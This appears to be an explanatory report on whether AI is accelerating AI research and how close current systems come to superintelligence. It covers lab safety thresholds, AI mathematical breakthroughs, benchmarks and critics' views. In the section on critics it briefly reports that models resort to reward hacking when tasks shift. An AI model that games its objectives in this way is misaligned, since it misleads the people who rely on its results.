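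### What a doubled pace implies for researchers

If AI made Anthropic's models improve twice as fast, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as productive. The day after the assessment came out, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in it, explained the reasoning.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Only the methods improved faster at Anthropic. If s is the share of earlier progress that came from methods, and methods now improve x times as fast, then overall progress speeds up by a factor of

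s × x + (1 − s)

For this to equal 2, x must be 3 if methods previously supplied half of the progress, or 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better methods, and only labour increases, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelve times in the Slack polls.

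The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, which makes the agreement less impressive. If labour is slightly more important than compute (an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5), the range of four to nine becomes 3.5 to 7.4. Still, the calculation explains how someone can feel ten times as productive at a company whose models are improving only twice as fast.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

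METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to match. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

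If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour is responsible for 55 per cent of the gain, measured in doublings. Multiplying that by METR's 80 per cent would make AI responsible for 44 per cent of the speed-up. Tadepalli also puts the share below half. His argument assumes that Anthropic did what it had reason to do, which only the company's records could confirm. Even if he is right, the smaller share would not make AI unimportant, because AI may have prompted the spending on chips.

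In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation for the faster improvement of AI models in which AI's own contribution to research plays little part. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to train long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI found an acceleration at about that time on three of four measures. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

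This would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as a reason its estimate might be too high. But this does not address the redacted evidence that led METR to credit AI.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a jump with no change in slope. That argument is hard to maintain when unreleased models are included, because they continue the faster trend.

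### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The company crosses it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

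METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

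This is a legitimate way to meet a threshold that covers expected progress, and it triggers the policy earlier than waiting for proof would, but it does not confirm METR's estimate. METR and the policy also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If that rate was higher than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would not be a doubling under the policy.

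### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

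Two companies in which AI writes most of the code report different effects on the pace of progress, which is good reason not to infer the pace from the share of code. The difference could be real, or it could come from the way each index combines its benchmarks. AI could also be helping even where the pace is steady. In the growth model that economists use, problems get harder as software improves, so progress at Google DeepMind might have slowed without AI's help.

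The emphasis changed a few weeks later, in an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI systems helping people to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs by itself and said people would continue to oversee it.

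The October report and the interview do not necessarily conflict. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and AI could well have helped it finish them sooner. But a company can release models more often without making more progress each year, and Kavukcuoglu did not give a new measurement of the index. His wording also shows how broadly the term is now used. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* similarly counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation, which would include a tool that only completes lines of code.

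### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI provided a different kind of evidence in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the pretraining loss of 13 models that the company had trained since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, in which companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

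Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

Steady growth in compute, the simplest explanation, cannot produce such a change. Suppose OpenAI had been using four times as much compute each year. Under a scaling law, each fourfold increase reduces the loss by about as much as the previous one, or slightly less. To match seven years' progress in one, the company would therefore need at least 4^7, or about 16,000, times as much compute within a year.

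A delayed increase in compute is more plausible. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then quickly use all the chips it had acquired during those years. On this account, the old rate of progress would be unusually low and the new one temporarily high, and ordinary human research would explain most of the change. The post treats this as the default explanation, though not a certain one.

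Better training data could also lower the loss, as could data that merely resembles the test. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better but may not improve at law or medicine. If OpenAI's models helped write the test code, later models trained on similar output might predict it even better. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to publish the loss on several kinds of text, including some that people wrote before AI could write code.

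Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effects of later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He identified the omission of later training as a weakness of basing limits on loss. Companies that had to stop at a given loss could do more reinforcement learning instead.

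OpenAI's record is therefore evidence that one part of its model-building has improved much faster, but it does not show why. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which implies he does not think it has happened yet.

### Signs of a self-sustaining loop

The code counts measure the use of AI, and the trials and staff polls are about individual productivity. The METR assessment, Google DeepMind's index and OpenAI's loss record concern the pace of model improvement. None of them measures whether the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself.

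A feedback loop would make progress keep speeding up even if the numbers of people and chips grew no faster than before. If Anthropic is only getting a late benefit from reasoning training, its models should keep improving at about twice the old rate. The rate should climb to three or four times the old one and beyond if better models are speeding up the research behind the next ones. To tell a feedback loop from heavy spending, outsiders would need to know how fast staff and experimental compute are growing.

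AI would also have to take over more of the work that people still do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system scored 62.8 per cent on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, up from 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted.

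In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters considered what evidence would change their minds. AI beating people at day-long research tasks would not have changed their views much, since many already expected that by 2027. Success at month-long, open-ended research projects would have raised their median probability of a threefold acceleration to only 20.5 per cent for experts and 18 per cent for superforecasters. Both groups evidently thought that AI could do excellent research without greatly speeding up the field.

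An experiment inside a company could be more informative. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would stop companies, for 60 to 90 days, from using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop its successor, 虎嗅网 reports. He proposed it as a safety measure, but it would also allow a company to test the model's effect on research. The company could give the model to half of its research teams after 60 days and to the rest after 90, with equal access to chips, and compare how much the two groups improved training methods in the month between. That would measure how much one generation of AI adds to the research behind the next, which determines whether the loop can sustain itself.

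## How close do current systems come to superintelligence?

Bostrom defines a superintelligent system as one that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. By December 2026, AI systems had reached that level in parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science, where they solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. They had not reached it across virtually all domains. In a 2026 test covering eleven scientific fields, the best system earned only about half of the marks when it had to work out its own method.

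### Three results from the autumn of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time. They call this a blow-up, or singularity. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against a blow-up by smoothing the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

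OpenAI's AI agents proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can blow up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution, in which a smooth outside force sets a resting fluid spinning. The vortex spirals inwards and becomes thinner, longer and faster. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth and the energy finite. Real fluids cannot do this because they consist of molecules, so the proof has no immediate practical use.

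According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof relies heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. They build a solution from infinitely many well-behaved layers that together produce a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But adding up the layers made the outside force rough, and the AI agents found a way to keep it smooth, as the prize problem requires.

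OpenAI's staff also directed the search. They set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems. For the Navier–Stokes conjecture, some groups of agents tried to prove it while others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used OpenAI's coding agent to pass the best ideas from one group to another.

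A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, about what 440 people work in a year. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

The credit is disputed. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published related results obtained with several AI models, including OpenAI's. In his statement, Buckmaster seems to suggest that OpenAI benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof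 of blow-up with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Whoever deserves the credit, both teams depended on AI to get further than Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had.

People contributed less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the combinations takes about 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. If so, a clever algorithm might multiply the work by only 1.3 for each extra variable, but algorithms could not bring that factor arbitrarily close to 1.

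OpenAI's model found an algorithm that does better. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time, which, apart from a less important factor, is

2^(a × n × log log n / √(log n))

where a is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any c. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 variables and does not fall to one half until n reaches 2^256, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm just tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

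The refutation therefore won't speed up any software, but it matters to theorists, who had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. Those results may still be true, but they have lost that support. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

*OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the model found the refutation on 16 October and that the Lean version was ready the next day. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its models had found the core of a similar algorithm on the same date with no human input. Most of the human work came afterwards. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) described another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had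 proposed the hypothesis, agreed to examine the refutation with Ryan Williams of MIT.

The third result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on larger matrices when it is applied to four blocks of each matrix, then to the blocks within those, and so on. Doubling n then multiplies the work by only seven, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it down to about 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*).

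Many researchers expected the exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices to be 2, the lowest conceivable value, since the answer alone has n² entries. OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4, so doubling n makes the work about 4.8 times as great for very large matrices. In October the company published a method that reaches 9/4, and on 24 November it published a 111-page paper, credited only to "OpenAI", proving that no method can have a lower exponent. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, reports that the group rebuilt the Lean proof independently and ran it through two different checking programs.

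The matrix multiplication proof is perhaps the best evidence of superhuman mathematics among the three. To prove a lower limit on the exponent, the AI had to rule out every method that would beat it, including those nobody has thought of. The result also contradicted what Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, calls a long-standing conjecture. The Navier–Stokes agents, by contrast, completed an approach that human specialists had already mostly worked out.

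In November 2026, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the prime numbers that had been open for nearly 170 years. But AI still fails on most of the hard problems it tries. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. He reports that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. No human mathematician could come close to that success rate on such a list, but the failures include P versus NP, the most famous question in Fortnow's field. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still believes that solving P versus NP needs techniques AI won't come up with on its own, but he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

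### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics suits AI partly because a program can check the answers, both during training and in a finished Lean proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what they intended. Szeider checked this for a Lean proof about the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but the bound is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

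Automatic checking explains only part of the agents' success. According to OpenAI, the agents had a Navier–Stokes proof in ordinary mathematical prose before another model translated it into Lean, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also came before its Lean version. During the search, the agents apparently had to judge much of their own reasoning without a formal checker. They may have learned to do this from problems with checkable answers, but they could also do it on long arguments that nobody had formalised.

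Failed attempts also do little harm in mathematics. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician had earlier asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee told it to try again, and about 60 copies worked for a day and a half and found a partial result. His later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". A drug company could not test 650 bad ideas on patients, and a government could not try 650 economic policies to see which one worked.

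Mathematicians can risk few failures because each may take years of a career. Scientific American reported that most serious mathematicians would not attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they saw it as a waste of time. Some of AI's advantage on famous problems may therefore come from attempting problems that mathematicians avoid. This advantage is real but will be smaller in fields where many people are already trying hard.

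### Research in eleven fields

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 research projects in 11 fields, including biology, astronomy, medicine and robotics, to measure breadth. In each project, an AI agent gets data and a goal, and a program compares its results with a reference solution. Each project comes in four versions that give the agent different amounts of help but have the same goal, data and scoring.

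In one project, the agent receives measurements of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to predict what it will look like later. The task comes in four versions. The first gives the equation behind the pattern and explains step by step how to solve it. The second describes the kind of equation and names suitable methods, but leaves out the steps. The third gives only the data and the goal. The fourth adds distractions, such as facts about unrelated equations, notes with wrong guesses, and chatter about sport.

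Across 18 combinations of model and software, the average score was 50.9 out of 100 with full instructions, 29.1 with only the method, 26.6 with no guidance and 27.0 with distractions. Without guidance, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting scored above 50, with 51.6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, because removing the steps lowered scores by 22 points and removing the name of the method lowered them by only two or three more. Knowing the method made no measurable difference for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, which scored 49.6 with the method and 51.6 without it. The agents also lost many points when they had complete instructions. The highest score on that version was 72.3, by Claude Opus 5, so carrying out a known procedure is a large part of the problem.

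The scores do not show how far AI is from the best human scientists, because Zhou and colleagues did not test any people. A specialist in biology might do poorly on the astronomy projects. The test also leaves out the models released that autumn, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. The attempts were fairly limited, too. The agents spent less than an hour on a typical project, whereas OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. More effort helps. Without guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.9 at a lower reasoning setting, about 11 points less than at the highest.

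Despite the test's name, a perfect score would not demonstrate superintelligence either. The projects have known, reproducible answers, so a score of 100 would mean that an agent could reproduce them in eleven fields without being told how. Such an agent would be a remarkable research assistant, but superintelligence would require going well beyond what the best people in those fields can do.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and ordinary jobs

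ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard set-up, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

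Which of Astra's scores matters more depends on what the test is for. The adapted set-up shows that the model can solve the puzzles with suitable software, which a company can build once and reuse. But people needed no special preparation, and part of being general is coping with situations that nobody has prepared for. Software also made a large difference in ASI-Bench, where Kimi K2.7 averaged 19.7 across the four versions with its maker's software and 27.3 with Anthropic's. Whichever Astra score is used, a system that went from almost nothing to at least 70 per cent in eight months has largely caught up with people on these puzzles, but it has not shown that it can greatly exceed them.

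A job requires more than solving a series of well-defined tasks. A system can score well on sixty separate projects and still need someone to decide which project comes next. An office manager has to notice that a supplier is about to fail, remember which colleague dislikes surprises, and decide how much time a complaint deserves. Even in programming, where AI is strongest, people still had to steer or correct most of Google DeepMind's code changes.

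Current AI systems also have difficulty learning on the job. A new employee can usually avoid repeating a mistake, but an AI agent has to rely on its saved notes. These work well for facts such as a customer's address, but less well for skills that a person gains over many conversations. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but that result is more than a year old, and better note-keeping may make the weakness less important in practice.

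Physical work is even harder to judge from these results. ASI-Bench includes robotics, but its agents work entirely in software, so a good score would not show that a machine could fold laundry or repair a boiler. Many definitions of superintelligence leave out physical work, but a system that couldn't do it would still need help with experiments in chemistry or medicine.

### Whether superhuman skills add up

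These results fit a pattern many researchers call uneven or "jagged" ability, in which AI surpasses specialists at one task and fails at another that people find easier. In mathematics, for example, Scientific American reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof that Lean confirmed, but the AI's English explanation was barely readable. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". Most mathematicians would find it much easier to explain a proof than to discover one of that importance.

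People also complained about the writing in OpenAI's October papers. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow replies that early versions of human proofs are often just as hard to follow, and recalls struggling as a student through a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. He thinks Claude is better than OpenAI's unreleased model at writing up proofs, though perhaps weaker at proving theorems. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and it has asked outside experts to help interpret them.

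Comparing different systems can exaggerate the unevenness. The model that solved Navier–Stokes was an internal one that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The models that struggled on ASI-Bench were older and had far less computing power. Part of the gap between the two results therefore comes from comparing the best AI of September, run at great expense, with ordinary AI from a few months earlier.

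An AI system with many strong abilities can still fail often because of one weak one. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An AI system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at nine of the steps and 30 per cent of the time at the tenth would complete the project 27 per cent of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.3). Making the nine good steps perfect would raise this only to 30 per cent. If a person took over the tenth step and succeeded 95 per cent of the time, they would complete 87 per cent of projects together. Such a team could outperform any group of people even though the AI alone would be unreliable.

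A collection of superhuman skills could amount to superintelligence only if it covered nearly every skill, including the ability to choose and combine the others. A computer with a chess engine, a theorem prover and a program that predicts protein structures has three superhuman abilities, but a person has to decide which program to run and what to do with the result. A general agent could make some of those decisions itself, using the specialised programs as tools. In the Navier–Stokes project, agents divided the work and exchanged 2.7 million messages, but OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents between problems and encouraged different approaches.

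### Two ways to read the remaining gaps

An optimist about AI progress can point out that the gaps are shrinking quickly wherever people measure them. ARC-AGI-3 is the most dramatic case, but ASI-Bench shows the same direction across successive versions of four model families:

| From the older model to the newer one | Points gained with full instructions | Points gained with only the goal and data |
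|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.7 to Kimi K3 | 11.4 | 8.0 |

Every model family improved at working without guidance. GPT models gained 11.6 points from one version to the next, reaching 40.9. At that rate, they would reach nearly 100 in about five more versions, though one step is a poor basis for a trend and the last points on a test are often the hardest. Still, it would be odd to treat the average score of 27 out of 100 as a lasting limit, since it covers 18 systems of very different quality.

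The table also provides some support for a more skeptical view. Three of the four families improved more at following instructions than at working without them, so human help added more points to the newer model's score than to the older one's. This may not be a real pattern, because scores vary by several points between runs and Claude Opus 5 had only one run. If it is real, models could score better and still depend on people.

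The broader skeptical argument is that AI improves fastest on tasks where success is easy to check, and that tests can measure progress only on those tasks. We would therefore expect rapid benchmark gains whether AI was about to surpass people at everything or would remain mediocre at whatever nobody can score. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because each of its environments has a definite solution, even though the agent has to discover what it is.

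Models' poor mathematical writing is a small exception, because writing is hard to score automatically, yet Fortnow already sees some models doing it better than others. There are also many kinds of checks between a Lean proof and no check at all. An agent studying an unknown pattern can test its equation against the measurements, and a manager eventually learns whether a new product sells. If models can learn from such slow and noisy feedback, hard-to-check work may just take them longer to master. Research taste would probably take longest, since people may disagree for decades about whether a problem was worth choosing.

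## Why do some researchers think it distant or a misleading goal?

Few critics now dispute that AI can prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove. They argue that this ability doesn't extend to most of what people do, that even very capable AI would change the world slowly, or that talk of superintelligence mainly serves the companies selling AI. The results of 2026 have weakened the technical argument that superintelligence is far off. They have done little to weaken the argument that economic effects will be slow, but the economy could change slowly even if superintelligence came early.

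### Abilities that language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs, expects the next breakthrough to come from something other than larger language models. He told a panel in Seoul in October 2026 that these models capture the knowledge in text, images and video but lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training.

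His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change after an action. In the version AMI Labs is developing, an encoder turns what a camera records into a list of numbers, s, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and the robot's action, a:

ŝₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

Training brings the system's prediction closer to the encoding of what the camera records next. To put a cup on a shelf, the robot can try many sequences of actions inside the model and carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to a cup on the shelf. Because the system predicts encodings rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves outside the window.

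World models are also unproven. 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs has proposed combining them with faster systems that control a robot's movements, and described a study in which robots succeeded at 70 per cent of their tasks. That success rate would be too low for most households.

Language models have become much better at working out cause and effect in on-screen tasks. For example, they have improved rapidly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, though these are far simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen. LeCun also makes a large exception to his criticism. The Korean news site iNews24 quotes him as saying that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge "except in mathematics and software development". Automated AI research depends most on those two fields.

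An older argument of LeCun's has fared worse. In lectures in 2023, he pointed out that language models write one token at a time, and that if each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000. But the formula assumes that no later step can repair a mistake, and models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning often correct earlier steps. If the formula applied to these models, AI agents could not have produced proofs that took days of work.

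Continual learning is harder to solve. Once a company releases a model, its parameters normally stay fixed. Training it further on each day's work can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the parameters to fit new material damages what the model learned earlier. Agents keep notes instead, which was enough for the 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes project. It is much less clear whether notes could replace ten years of experience in a job.

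As a workaround, *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests paying people to record themselves doing a job and adding the recordings to the next model's training run. Every copy of that model would then have the skill. This would suit common jobs that change slowly, but a hospital that revises its procedures every month could not wait for the next model.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel spent a year and a half arguing that such gaps make models less productive, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all office work. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that by 2030 AI would at least equal the best human experts in every field.

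He reasons that AI research depends less on the missing abilities than most jobs do. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can measure both. An AI system that does research but lacks continual learning might therefore discover how to give its successor that ability. This depends on whether testing many ideas would be enough or the discovery would need the kind of judgment that AI still lacks.

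Language models also need far more examples than people do. A thirteen-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text. This difference matters most where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or a new kind of machine. But a trained model can learn from a few examples in its instructions, so needing more training data does not make it slow to learn afterwards.

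Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions what models learn from a few examples. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), she and her colleagues had models solve visual puzzles and state the rule behind each one. On text versions of the puzzles, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. Such a rule can give the right answer to one puzzle but fail on a slightly different one. The models tested are more than a year old, and scores have improved since then, but scores only measure whether answers are right, so they can't rule out that models still rely on superficial features.

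Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, makes a similar criticism of newer systems. He argues that models do well only on tasks close to those they trained on, and that small changes lead to failure or reward hacking. Companies can train a model for almost any particular task with a clear standard of success, but somebody has to write the standard. Mathematics is the best case because a theorem's statement already specifies what counts as success. In chip design, according to Kruer, a typical processor project has about three engineers, and sometimes five, specifying and checking the work for every one designing it, so most of the staff would still have jobs if AI did all the design work.

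Some evidence from AI research itself supports him. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. Leading conferences also reject most human submissions, but Kapoor and colleagues describe the rejections of the AI papers as unambiguous. These are their first results, and they plan to repeat the test with better models.

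Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026). He argues that it doesn't amount to AGI, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months. That is a fair reading of this proof, but it doesn't apply to all of the autumn's results, since Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm without human input.

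Even if the critics are right about all these abilities, the limit they have found applies to language models, which are only one kind of AI. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, compares the debate to planning fences for a cloned tyrannosaur when nobody can clone one (Newport, 2025, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*). A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that human brains must work by some algorithm, and that chips could run it faster and at larger scale. He added that several prominent skeptics of language models, including LeCun and Chollet, still think superintelligence is plausible or even likely within twenty years.

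Another reader objected that mind-reading should be possible for the same reason, since thoughts are physical, yet nobody is close to it. The existence of brains shows that general intelligence can be built, but not how long the engineering will take. If superintelligence needs a new method, extrapolating from the progress of language models is the wrong way to predict its date, whether the predicted date is early or late.

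### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy slowly, over decades, even if models keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the adoption of those products. It divides adoption into individuals learning to use a product and organisations changing to suit it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built around it is the product. Individuals start by making simple apps, and society might eventually adapt to software so cheap that everybody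 has their own.

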